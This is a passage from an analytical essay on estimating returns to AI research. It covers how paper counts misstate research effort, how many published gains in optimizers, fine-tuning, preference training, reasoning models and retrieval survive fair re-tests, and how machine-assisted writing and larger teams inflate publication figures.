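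Another weakness of effective input as a measure of effort is that it comes close to measuring output. If every improvement that held up raised efficiency by the same percentage, E would be proportional to the growth rate of A and would contain no separate information about effort. In the vision illustration with a falling share, E rises nearly 300-fold over the decade while efficiency keeps growing at the same rate. The average paper that holds up must therefore contribute about a three-hundredth as much at the end as at the start. An r based on E reflects this fall in the value of each such paper, but not any increase in the number of attempts needed to produce one.

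A raw paper count is not a reliable measure of cost either. It gives every paper the same weight, although an illusory gain from a few days of tuning may cost far less than a new method that works. If a paper that does not hold up costs a fraction c as much as one that does, total cost is proportional to

P × (s + c(1 − s)).

This measure equals the paper count when c = 1 and effective input when c = 0. With c = 0.5 and the invented fall in the surviving share from 60% to 30%, the average cost per paper falls by 19% and r for computer vision is 1.50, with a range of 1.45 to 1.63. If the aim is to measure cost, correcting fully for the surviving share therefore overcorrects unless failed papers cost almost nothing.

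The stronger argument for the correction is that it could improve forecasts. Ekerdt and Wu call the fall in researchers' ability transitional, because it should stop once research no longer takes a growing share of the workforce. The share of papers that hold up could also settle at a lower level. From then on, each doubling of papers would double effective input. Even for someone who counts all the effort spent on failed papers, 1.63 would then predict future progress better than the paper-based 1.45, which would project a one-time loss of quality into the future as if it were permanent.

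If the share falls because research gets harder, on the other hand, the loss is permanent. As real improvements become smaller, for example, they may be harder to tell from noise. Writing s = A^(−γ), where γ (gamma) measures how quickly the share falls as efficiency rises, turns the law into

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−(β + λγ)) P^λ.

The loss is now part of the exponent on A and continues for as long as efficiency rises. The paper-based r correctly includes it, and a forecaster who removed it would be too optimistic. To choose between 1.45 and 1.63, a forecaster therefore needs to know why the share fell, and can't learn that from the growth rates alone.

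### Illusory gains and the duplication effect

The surviving share might also fall because the field gets crowded. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), a formal model of scientific careers, long publication lists help researchers get jobs, so methods that produce more papers spread even if they are less reliable. Newly hired biologists had an average of 22 publications in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005. But *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) argues that researchers can lengthen their lists by collaborating more, without doing worse work on any one paper. Longer lists are therefore weak evidence that the surviving share fell.

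If crowding does lower the share, a simple way to write it is s = P^(−δ), where δ (delta) measures how strongly the share responds to the number of papers. Effective input is then P^(1−δ), and the law becomes

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) P^(λ(1−δ)).

The exponent on papers is λ(1 − δ), which is lower than λ, so illusory gains add to the duplication effect. An exponent estimated from paper counts already accounts for them, and also correcting the count would subtract the same loss twice.

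In the vision illustration, the share halves while the number of papers doubles 9.2 times, so δ is 1/9.2, or about 0.11. If λ is 0.8 for effective input, it is about 0.71 for papers. Doubling the number of papers then speeds up progress by 64%. Someone who first adjusted the paper count down for falling quality and then applied 0.71 would predict 55%.

A similar mistake is to apply an r estimated from effective input to the raw number of papers. Suppose that papers rise another 100-fold, or 6.6 doublings, and the share that holds up keeps falling at the same rate. Multiplying 6.6 by 1.45, the r for raw papers, gives 9.6 doublings of efficiency. Effective input doubles only 5.9 times, and multiplying that by its r of 1.63 also gives 9.6. Multiplying 6.6 by 1.63 gives 10.8, which is too high because it ignores the falling share.

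Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in the supplement to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, avoid this by including ability and λ separately in one equation, with λ applying to the ability-adjusted input. They report patent data consistent with falling quality. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations for their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of each patent. The gap hardly changes after also allowing for the type of technology and the number of co-inventors. They caution that less experience could explain part of the gap.

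Illusory gains caused by crowding are unlikely to explain a strong duplication effect on their own. To reduce λ from 1 to 0.5, δ would have to be 0.5, which means the share of papers that hold up would fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of papers. In computer vision, where the number of papers grew almost 600-fold, a share that began at 60% would have ended at about 2.5%.

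Other causes of duplication do not change the share of papers that hold up. In the model of *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), researchers have to spend more of their time learning what others have found as the community grows. Doubling the number of researchers therefore less than doubles the rate of progress, even though every discovery is real. When two teams independently find the same improvement, both papers pass a re-test, but efficiency rises only once.

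## Re-tests of published gains and how many survive

Nobody has measured what share of published gains holds up across AI research as a whole. Re-tests in a number of small fields have found shares ranging from none to all. A constant share cancels out of r, so today's share matters mainly because it limits how far the share can have fallen. If one gain in six holds up today, the share has fallen at most sixfold. A sixfold fall between 2012 and 2022 would raise r for computer vision from 1.45 to about 2.0.

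### Optimizers for language models

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers it learns, during training. Most developers of language models use AdamW, and many papers claim that a new optimizer gets the same result 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that clearly lowered the final loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. They then worked out each alternative's speedup, which is 1.3 if AdamW would need 1.3 times as much training data to reach the same loss.

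On models of up to 520 million parameters, seven of the ten optimizers beat AdamW in nearly every setting, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast. Lion and Adam-mini, which use less memory, trained about as fast as AdamW. The tenth, Sophia, showed no significant speedup, although its inventors had claimed it was twice as fast.

Weak baselines explain much of the gap between claims and results. Several earlier papers had run AdamW with settings published for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, a speedup as large as most of the claimed gains. Soap's inventors had tuned their baseline properly, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times came closest to the measured one.

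The advantage also shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best optimizers were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and the models they produced did no better on ten standard tests. The average score was 67.0 with Muon, one of the fastest optimizers, and 67.2 with AdamW. A fitted trend predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

That prediction depended on how the models were trained. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept the overall size of each weight matrix fixed instead of letting it drift and gradually shrinking it, as is usual. With this change, Muon kept a speedup of 20–30% at 1.2 billion parameters. At 8 billion, it finished with a lower loss than AdamW, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains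 of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) also reports gains that persist in larger models, and attributes them to a better way of carrying settings over from small ones.

Muon's gain also depends on whether a comparison holds data or training time equal. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained small models on two language tasks and two vision tasks, with five random seeds for each. With equal amounts of data, Muon reached a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs of runs. But the standard Muon code processed data less than half as fast as AdamW. With equal training time, Muon still did better on vision, but AdamW did better on language by 3–7%. The largest model had 34 million parameters, and better code makes Muon's slowdown much smaller in large runs.

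Akhtar and colleagues also looked at how much tuning each optimizer needs. A team that tried only one of their 23 configurations, picked at random, would on average fall 13.7% short of the best result with Muon and 7.5% short with AdamW. A lower pretraining loss also may not lead to better results after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that which optimizer does better after fine-tuning depends on the amount of pretraining data.

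### Variants of popular fine-tuning methods

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a particular task. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does this with fewer computing resources by keeping the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Many papers propose improved versions. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, re-tested nine of them against plain LoRA and searched for the best learning rate for each.

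One of the nine, PiSSA, starts the additional weights at different values. In one set of runs on mathematics problems with a model of a billion parameters, the results for PiSSA and plain LoRA were:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% correct | 13.7% correct |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% correct | 15.5% correct |
| Best rate for each method | 20.5% correct | 20.7% correct |

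A team that fixed the learning rate in advance could have published a large gain for either method. When the learning rate is tuned for both, the difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs. On the smallest model, all nine variants and plain LoRA finished within 0.84 percentage points of one another. Lee and colleagues tested only four variants on the larger models, where the gaps stayed below two percentage points at the main setting.

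They also checked how 64 earlier papers on LoRA had chosen their settings. Of these, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned all three settings the audit covered. Some gains do survive fair tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that the best score of one variant, RaSA, was significantly above plain LoRA's on a set of language tasks. Lee and colleagues also mention LoRA-One, whose inventors searched over learning rates and still reported an improvement of about 2%.

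Direct preference optimization (DPO) is another method with many variants. It trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 19 variants with the original on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the same data and five seeds for each. None was significantly better than DPO at school mathematics after correcting for the 19 comparisons. One variant, SimPO, scored 11.5 points lower than DPO, but on a 7-billion-parameter model it scored higher, at 85.8% against 83.9%.

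The same thing happened in model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models through arithmetic on their weights. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that TIES-Merging, a refinement of the earlier method Task Arithmetic, usually improved on the original model, but consistently by less than Task Arithmetic did. A paper that compared TIES-Merging only with the original model could report a real gain without advancing the field.

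### Models that reason about mathematics

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-ran published reasoning models on the same hardware and software. They chose the best settings for each model and averaged its scores over ten seeds on the smallest tests. One popular test, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Across tests and models, the standard deviation between seeds was 5 to 15 points, about the size of the gains that many earlier papers had reported.

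Six of the projects used reinforcement learning to improve small models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had already trained to reason. (I leave out a seventh, which aimed mainly at shorter answers.) Only one, DeepScaleR, showed clear gains across the tests. Two showed modest gains, and three showed no significant gains. One of those three, Open-RS, had originally reported gains of 10–15%.

Reinforcement learning did better on models that had not yet learned to reason. All four such projects improved on their starting model, but only one, Open Reasoner Zero, consistently beat the version that the model's developers had trained to follow instructions. The share of gains that held up therefore depends on the comparison. Gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, were more reliable. All six models trained this way beat their baseline on both the 2024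 and 2025 AIME.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested released models without repeating the training, so a method that got lucky in its one training run would still pass. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 12 training seeds per method to compare ways of choosing which problems and answers a model learns from during reinforcement learning. Training with equal weight on all the data raised the average score by 7.8 points. None of eight methods that selected or reweighted answers clearly improved on that, and none of three methods that kept adjusting the mix of subjects clearly beat a fixed mix. Some of the eleven were versions of published methods, and others were variants the researchers created for comparison.

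GRPO, the training method underlying all of these, does seem to hold up. It has a model write several answers to each problem and learn from how they compare. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with a tuned version of a simpler method, which samples many answers and trains on the correct ones. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher on the test problems. Part of the evidence is less clear, because training a model only to format its answers properly raised one of the scores even more.

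### Earlier re-tests

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural networks for recommending products or films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In a larger study in 2021, the same group found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

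Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together. In 2020, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim re-tested published methods for doing this in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* and found that years of reported progress had brought marginal improvements at best. They later did a similar check of domain adaptation, where a model must work on a new kind of data, and again found smaller differences between methods than the literature suggested.

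In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested many proposed changes to the Transformer. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. The few that did included new activation functions and a simpler form of normalization, both of which later became common in language models.

Other audits assess papers without re-running the experiments. In 2024, McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve equations from fluid dynamics better than a standard method. They judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. Some of the gains in those 60 papers may still be real, because a method that beats a weak baseline may also beat a strong one.

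*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) is a more recent audit of this kind. SMOTE creates artificial examples of rare classes, such as fraudulent payments, so that a classifier has more of them to learn from. Of 69 studies that proposed a new version, 68 reported that theirs was the best overall. The exception was the only study with a preregistered protocol. Because almost every study reported a win, the reported results are very little help in predicting which gains would survive a re-test.

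The best-known contrary evidence comes from image classification. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the standard benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but models that scored better on the old test generally scored better on the new one too.

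This result supports using ImageNet to measure progress in computer vision, because it shows that researchers had not simply fitted their models to one set of test images. But some papers' gains may still have come from better tuning rather than from their new ideas, since a better-tuned model would also do better on new images.

Published gains for small reasoning models have held up less well on new tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that FastCuRL beat its starting model by 7.6 points on the 2024 AIME but by only 4.7 on the 2025 AIME. DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model hardly changed, at 8.3 and 8.0 points. Each test has only 30 problems, so differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

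### The shares side by side

The table gives the shares that I could work out from these re-tests.

| Re-test | Gains tested | What was held equal | How many held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 optimizers, models up to 520 million parameters | Tuning, data, model size | 7 of 10 were faster than AdamW; 0 of 4 reached a claimed twofold speedup |
| Lee and colleagues | 9 LoRA variants | Tuning, data | 0 of 9 were consistently better |
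| Li | 19 DPO variants | Data, settings, number of seeds | 0 of 19 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 6 reinforcement learning projects, models that already reasoned | Hardware, software, number of seeds | 1 of 6 clearly; 3 of 6 counting modest gains |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 4 reinforcement learning projects, other models | Same | 4 of 4 against the starting model; 1 of 4 against the developers' version |
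| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 6 models trained on worked solutions | Same | 6 of 6 |
| Liang and colleagues | 11 ways of choosing training data | Training method, data, seeds | 0 of 11 |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, 2019 | 7 recommendation networks | Tuning of baselines | 1 of 7 against simple methods |

Averaging the last column would not estimate the share of AI gains that hold up, partly because auditors tend to choose fields where they already suspect a problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues started from a growing number of inconsistent claims, and Wen and colleagues from large claimed speedups that few developers were using. Suppose that 70% of gains hold up in eight fields and 10% in two others. If auditors study only those two, they will report 10%, although the average across all ten is 58%.

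The selection of papers within a field can also make the survival rate too low or too high. Most of these re-tests compare later variants with an original method, such as LoRA or DPO. The original is the baseline, so the paper that introduced it never counts as a success. On the other hand, auditors usually need working code, and papers without it may be less reliable. If the 11 recommendation networks that auditors could not reproduce counted as failures, the share in the last row would fall from one in seven to one in 18.

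The re-tests also use different standards for whether a gain holds up. Wen and colleagues looked for any speedup, while Li required a difference that stayed significant after correcting for 19 comparisons. ORPO, a DPO variant, beat DPO by 4.1 points with p = 0.013, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 but not Li's threshold of 0.0026. The choice of test problems can matter just as much. When Liang and colleagues scored the same nine training runs on mostly mathematical problems and then on a balanced set of subjects, the two rankings were negatively correlated.

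Failing to find a gain also does not show that the gain is zero. With the variation between runs that Li observed, a variant as consistent as ORPO would have needed a lead of about six points to pass, so smaller real improvements could go undetected. The 12 seeds used by Liang and colleagues give more precise results but still cannot rule out small gains.

The re-test may also be badly tuned. Li used the same learning rate for every DPO variant, although Lee and colleagues found that the best rate for LoRA variants can differ by a factor of ten or more. A fixed rate can hide a real gain as easily as create a false one. Even careful re-tests can disagree. Another optimizer benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues found the reverse, and think the main reason for the disagreement is that Semenov and colleagues used much smaller batches, which favour Mars.

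A gain may appear only at a certain scale. In 2022, DeepMind researchers corrected an earlier rule for dividing computing between model size and training data. The correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, makes little difference at the model sizes used to derive the earlier rule, but it matters more as models grow. A re-test on small models would have found almost no gain, and most re-tests use small models because large ones cost too much to train repeatedly.

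### Weighting gains by their size

The surviving share counts every gain that holds up as one, however large it is. An alternative is to add up the gains that re-tests confirm and divide by the gains that the papers claimed:

size-weighted share = (confirmed doublings of efficiency) / (claimed doublings of efficiency).

A speedup of 1.3, for example, is about 0.38 of a doubling.

The two shares differ widely for optimizers. Wen and colleagues list claimed speedups for five of the optimizers they tested. The claimed speedup was 2x for four of them and 1.4x for Soap, or about 4.5 doublings in total. Four of the five beat AdamW in the tests, so the yes-or-no share is 80%. But Muon and Soap were only about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, Mars and Cautious were roughly 1.2 times as fast at most, and Sophia was no faster. These measured speedups total about 1.3 doublings, so the size-weighted share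 is 29%.

The size-weighted share can also be the higher of the two, because a few improvements account for most of the progress. To trace where the gains in language models came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed. For most improvements, the increase was less than a factor of 2.

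Gundlach and colleagues found much larger gains from two changes whose value grows with scale, Chinchilla scaling and the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. By extending these trends to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The two changes made up 88% of that gain, measured in doublings.

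The reconstruction covers eight kinds of improvement. If a re-test confirmed only the two large ones and rejected the other six, 25% of the improvements would survive by count, but 88% would survive when weighted by size. This is an extreme case, since most of the six seem to help a little.

The 88% is also uncertain. It extrapolates from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters to models that used vastly more computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which gave the widely used estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, concluded that such scale-dependent gains were negligible. Gundlach and colleagues leave a 6.5-fold gap between the two totals unexplained, though better training data may account for some of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 commentary on their work, adds that they left out techniques for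 handling long texts.

Gains that hold up individually may also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they had tested, including the switch from LSTMs, and got a factor of 21.7. Making all the changes together gave only 7.9. Measured in doublings, about a third of the expected progress disappeared, even though each individual gain was real. Neither kind of share measures this loss, because re-tests usually compare one method at a time with a baseline.

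If most progress depends on scale, the value of a past improvement depends on how much computing is available. Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithms have mostly helped large models, but suggest this is because researchers developed them while computing budgets were growing quickly. With a fixed budget, researchers might have looked for different improvements, and a different set of papers might have held up.

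## Whether the surviving share has changed over time

Nobody seems to have applied exactly the same re-test to a field's papers from two different periods, which would show whether the surviving share has risen or fallen. The closest case is document retrieval (ranking documents by their relevance to a query), where researchers surveyed published gains in 2009 and again in 2019. Language models have also made papers quicker to write since late 2022, so a paper may now represent less work than it used to, which is another reason to distrust paper counts.

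### Two surveys of document retrieval

Retrieval is unusually easy to audit because its researchers have shared test collections since the 1990s. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST, provides documents, queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Teams submit their rankings, and TREC records the scores. A common score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the relevant documents come near the top. When a later paper claims an improvement on the same collection, readers can compare its score with the original teams' scores.

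In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a short companion to *Improvements that don't add up* (2009), Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues found 108 papers from two leading conferences that reported scores on TREC collections. A great many claimed significant improvements, but scores for ordinary search showed no upward trend over the decade. Terrier, a free search engine, did better on one collection than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Scores kept improving only on the task of finding the key web pages on a topic.

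Ten years later, in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected every paper they could find with results on a single 2004 TREC collection. The two surveys compare as follows.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 1998–2008 | 2005–2018 |
| Papers with scores | 108 | 109 |
| Test collections | 11, and many variants of them | 1 |
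| Trend in scores for ordinary search | None | None |
| Papers that beat the best original TREC entry | 3 | 6 |

A difference of three papers could easily be chance, and the surveys cover four of the same years. Beating the best original entry is also a much stricter test than improving on a fair baseline, so neither 3% nor 6% measures the surviving share. The surveys contain no evidence that the share changed, but they include so few successes that a halving or doubling could have gone undetected.

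Baselines did not get noticeably better either. In a third of the papers that Yang and colleagues surveyed, the baseline scored below the median TREC entry from 2004. This was true of 8 of the 18 papers on neural networks and 28 of the 91 others, a difference that could again be due to chance. Yang and colleagues also added five neural models to a well-tuned older method that expands the query with words from the top results. Only one improved it significantly, raising average precision from 0.303 to 0.315.

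There is some evidence that gains became less reliable between the two surveys. In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) tested ways of making search results more varied on 71 existing systems. One method significantly improved 95% of the weak systems but only 10% of the strong ones. Armstrong and colleagues had found that the benefits of standard techniques usually added up. Kharazmi and colleagues conclude that this had become less common, perhaps because newer improvements were smaller. The comparison is not quite fair, because the earlier test used techniques such as reducing words to their stems, which had become standard partly because they worked.

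Kharazmi and colleagues also argue that the 2009 survey made published results look worse than they should have, because it compared results for short queries with TREC records that teams had set using longer descriptions of what the user wanted. When only short queries are compared, most published results on two of the collections beat the TREC record.

The scores might also be flat because old collections understate the performance of new methods. A neural model might find relevant documents that nobody judged in the 1990s, and the scoring would treat them as irrelevant. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, had assessors judge 3,842 more documents for a 1999 collection. Only 158 were relevant, and the ranking of 134 systems barely changed.

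By then the evidence for neural methods had improved. Jimmy Lin, whose 2018 essay had prompted the second survey, withdrew his criticism a year later in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021). Voorhees and colleagues mention Transformer-based systems that beat even the best original entry on the 2004 collection. Their own Transformer, which they trained on other data and ran once without tuning, scored only 0.273, about the same as query expansion at 0.275.

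Scores can jump like this without any change in the surviving share. If one good idea raises scores across a field, most papers proposing refinements to that idea may still report illusory gains. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey for papers published after 2018.

### Mistakes in published papers

Evidence on other kinds of quality is more recent. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and numbers that contradict each other, in 2,500 papers from a journal and two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. At NeurIPS, the average number of mistakes found per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. At ICLR, it rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025.

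The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 83%. In a separate test, the system found 60% of the mistakes they had planted. False alarms and missed mistakes would not create a trend on their own if their rates were the same for papers from every year. Longer appendices do not explain the NeurIPS trend either, since mistakes also became more common in the first ten pages.

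But most of these mistakes are minor, and a misprinted formula does not invalidate a measured speedup. A paper can also have an untuned baseline without any of the errors that Bianchi and colleagues looked for. Their result is consistent with a falling surviving share if carelessness about formulas goes together with carelessness about baselines, but it cannot be used to estimate the size of the fall.

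### More papers from the same researchers

Language models can inflate paper counts by reducing the work each paper takes, even if the surviving share stays constant. If a paper takes half as much work as before, the count overstates effort, whether or not failed projects are included in the research input. The formula for the bias is the same as before, with effort per paper in place of the surviving share.

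Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Science*) searched the abstracts of 1.2 million arXiv preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 for signs of machine-assisted writing. They used the date of each author's first flagged abstract as the date that author adopted language models, then compared the author's output with that of similar researchers who had not adopted them. Adoption was associated with 36% more papers per month. The estimates were 53% for biology preprints and 60% for social science preprints.

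The arXiv figure leaves out the core AI fields because the researchers wanted to separate the effect of using AI from the boom in studying it, so applying the figure to AI papers is extrapolation. The figure also may not reflect a causal effect. Authors who are about to publish a lot have more abstracts for the detector to flag, so the apparent date of adoption may partly reflect a productive period. The detector also misses people who heavily edit AI-generated text.

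Some of the pattern does seem to reflect faster writing. On arXiv, the increase was 43% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 24% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, as we would expect if the tools mainly save time on writing in English. But researchers can spend the saved time on research. If a researcher uses an extra month to run another set of experiments, the additional paper reflects real research effort.

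Kusumegi and colleagues examined how well writing style predicts a paper's quality. In papers without signs of machine assistance, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference. In machine-assisted papers, the relationship reversed. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024, so it extends to machine learning. They conclude that polished text often hides a weak contribution. But reviewers rarely re-run experiments, so their scores are a poor guide to whether a gain would survive a re-test.

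### Larger teams

In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found less sign of a general boom. Brand examined twenty years of arXiv records and the full text of about 70,000 papers. The AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, growing far faster than the other large categories. The average paper did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. In a sample of 4,800 proofs, GPT-5.4 found errors at least as often in those from 2025 as in those from earlier years, so authors do not seem to be using AI to remove mistakes on a large scale.

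The steady number of results per paper is some evidence against the idea that researchers are dividing the same work among more papers. But the chairs of ICML, one of the three large machine learning conferences, believe that some are. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many submissions with small variations on one theme, and say that generative AI has made the problem worse. The number of results per paper could still hold steady if AI has also made it easier to fill each paper with tables and figures.

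Brand then looked at authors who had posted to arXiv before 2020. The number of papers with their names on them rose sharply, but their output was roughly flat when Brand split the credit for each paper equally among its authors. They were mostly joining larger teams. This also casts some doubt on how much of the 36% increase is extra research, since an author's monthly paper count rises whenever they join another team.

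Larger teams can also inflate the yearly count of unique authors. If 100 researchers work in pairs and each pair finishes a paper every two years, they publish 25 papers a year with 50 different authors. If each paper then also lists two colleagues who gave some advice and have no other paper that year, the same 25 papers have 100 authors. The author count doubles while the amount of research stays the same. The count does not change if the added colleagues were already publishing that year.

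Dividing the credit does not solve this. The shares for each paper add up to one, so the total of everyone's shares is still the number of papers.

A conference submission rule may soon make the problem worse. For its 2027 conference, ICLR limits each author to one submission with no qualified reviewer among its authors. The chairs acknowledge that this creates an incentive for "gift authorships", in which qualified people put their names on work they did not contribute to.

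### Submissions and machine-written text

Conference submissions have grown quickly for years, but the recent growth is faster. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 18% a year, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR submissions grew by 39% a year from 2018 to 2024, when they reached 7,243, and then by 65% a year to 19,619 in 2026. At the earlier rate, ICLR would have received about 14,000 in 2026.

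ICML (2026) reports 24,661 submissions and 6,552 accepted papers. A forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, quotes an email from the organisers that gives 12,107 submissions and 3,260 accepted papers for the previous year. The submission figures are not exactly comparable because the 2025 number leaves out papers rejected without review. Still, accepted papers doubled, so counting only those would also have shown a surge.

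Rejected papers often go to the next conference, so submissions can rise faster than the number of distinct papers. The chairs of ICLR point out that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could do a substantial part of research. But they say much of the rapid recent rise across machine learning conferences comes from papers with no qualified reviewer among the authors. Such papers made up about 20% of ICLR submissions in 2026. The chairs rejected a quarter of them without review, and the rest were accepted at about half the rate for papers by committee members.

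Estimates of how much text is machine-written vary with the method, but they are rising. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimate that language models had modified text in up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates that the machine-generated share of non-review arXiv papers rose from 6.2% in 2023 to 18.9% in 2025.

NeurIPS (2026) reports the sharpest increase in text flagged as machine-written. Its organisers ran a commercial detector on about a thousand submissions a year to the datasets and evaluations track. The detector flagged at least half of the text in 5.6% of the 2025 papers and 43.7% of the 2026 papers. It flags passages of around 300 words at a time, so these scores may overstate the amount of machine-written text. Pangram, which makes the detector, classified 61% of submissions to ICLR 2026 as mostly human-written and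 several hundred as fully machine-generated.

None of these figures measures how much research went into a paper. A team can spend a year on experiments and have a model write them up in an afternoon. If AI agents also run the experiments, they may add research input that counts of papers and authors don't measure well.

### How much cheaper writing could change r

Suppose that papers increase by 40% a year, close to the long-run growth in ICLR submissions, and that half of the increase comes from cheaper writing. Research effort then grows by 20% a year. The growth-ratio estimate uses logarithmic growth rates, which are log 1.4 = 0.336 for papers and log 1.2 = 0.182 for effort, so

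(true r) / (paper-based r) = 0.336/0.182 = 1.85.

A paper-based r of 0.8 should have been about 1.5, which is on the other side of the threshold for accelerating progress. (If "half" refers to the logarithmic growth rate instead, the factor is exactly 2.)

The error would be this large only if the labour needed to write a paper kept falling throughout the period. After two years of such growth, there would be 36% more papers than the research effort warranted, since (1.4/1.2)² = 1.36. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same increase among researchers who adopted language models, so the whole field could reach it only if every researcher adopted them within two years and none of the extra papers reflected extra work. After that, the excess would keep growing only if the tools saved still more labour per paper. They may well do so, since reasoning models and capable research agents arrived after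 the data end.

If only the last two years of a ten-year period were affected, the error would be much smaller. A paper-based r of 0.8 should then have been 0.88.

### Which estimates this affects

The evidence suggests that paper counts have grown faster than the research behind them since 2022, which would make paper-based estimates of r too low. This evidence is weak because the best measurement of extra papers excludes AI research, the detectors measure prose, and nobody has re-tested comparable samples of gains from before and after ChatGPT. Other changes could push the surviving share up. For example, Brand found that a growing share of papers link to their code, which makes it easier to build on a strong baseline and to catch a weak one.

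Machine-assisted writing had little effect on most published estimates of r. Besiroglu's dissertation dates from 2020, and the four author-based estimates by Erdil and colleagues cover periods ending between 2018 and 2022. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, too late to have much effect on even the latest of these. The 2025 estimates by Ho and Whitfill could be affected only to the extent that their counts run past 2022.

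For the older estimates, the two retrieval surveys are still the most direct evidence of how the share changed over time, and they show little change in either direction. Retrieval is a small field with its own practices, so the trend in computer vision could have been different. Extending the vision estimate to 2026 also requires deciding how much of the recent surge in papers to count as research.

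## Counting only the papers that prove useful

If paper counts grow faster than research, one fix is to drop the papers that add nothing or give more weight to the useful ones. This can change the estimates a lot. But it also makes the measure of research effort depend on success, which effort is supposed to explain.

### All publications or only clinical trials

Bloom and colleagues measured research input for their medical cases in two ways. They first counted every publication in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, with a subject heading such as "Neoplasms" (tumours). They then counted only those that PubMed also labels as clinical trials, which test treatments on people. They divided years of life saved by each count to calculate research productivity.

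| Disease and period | Growth in all publications | Fall in productivity per publication | Growth in trials | Fall in productivity per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
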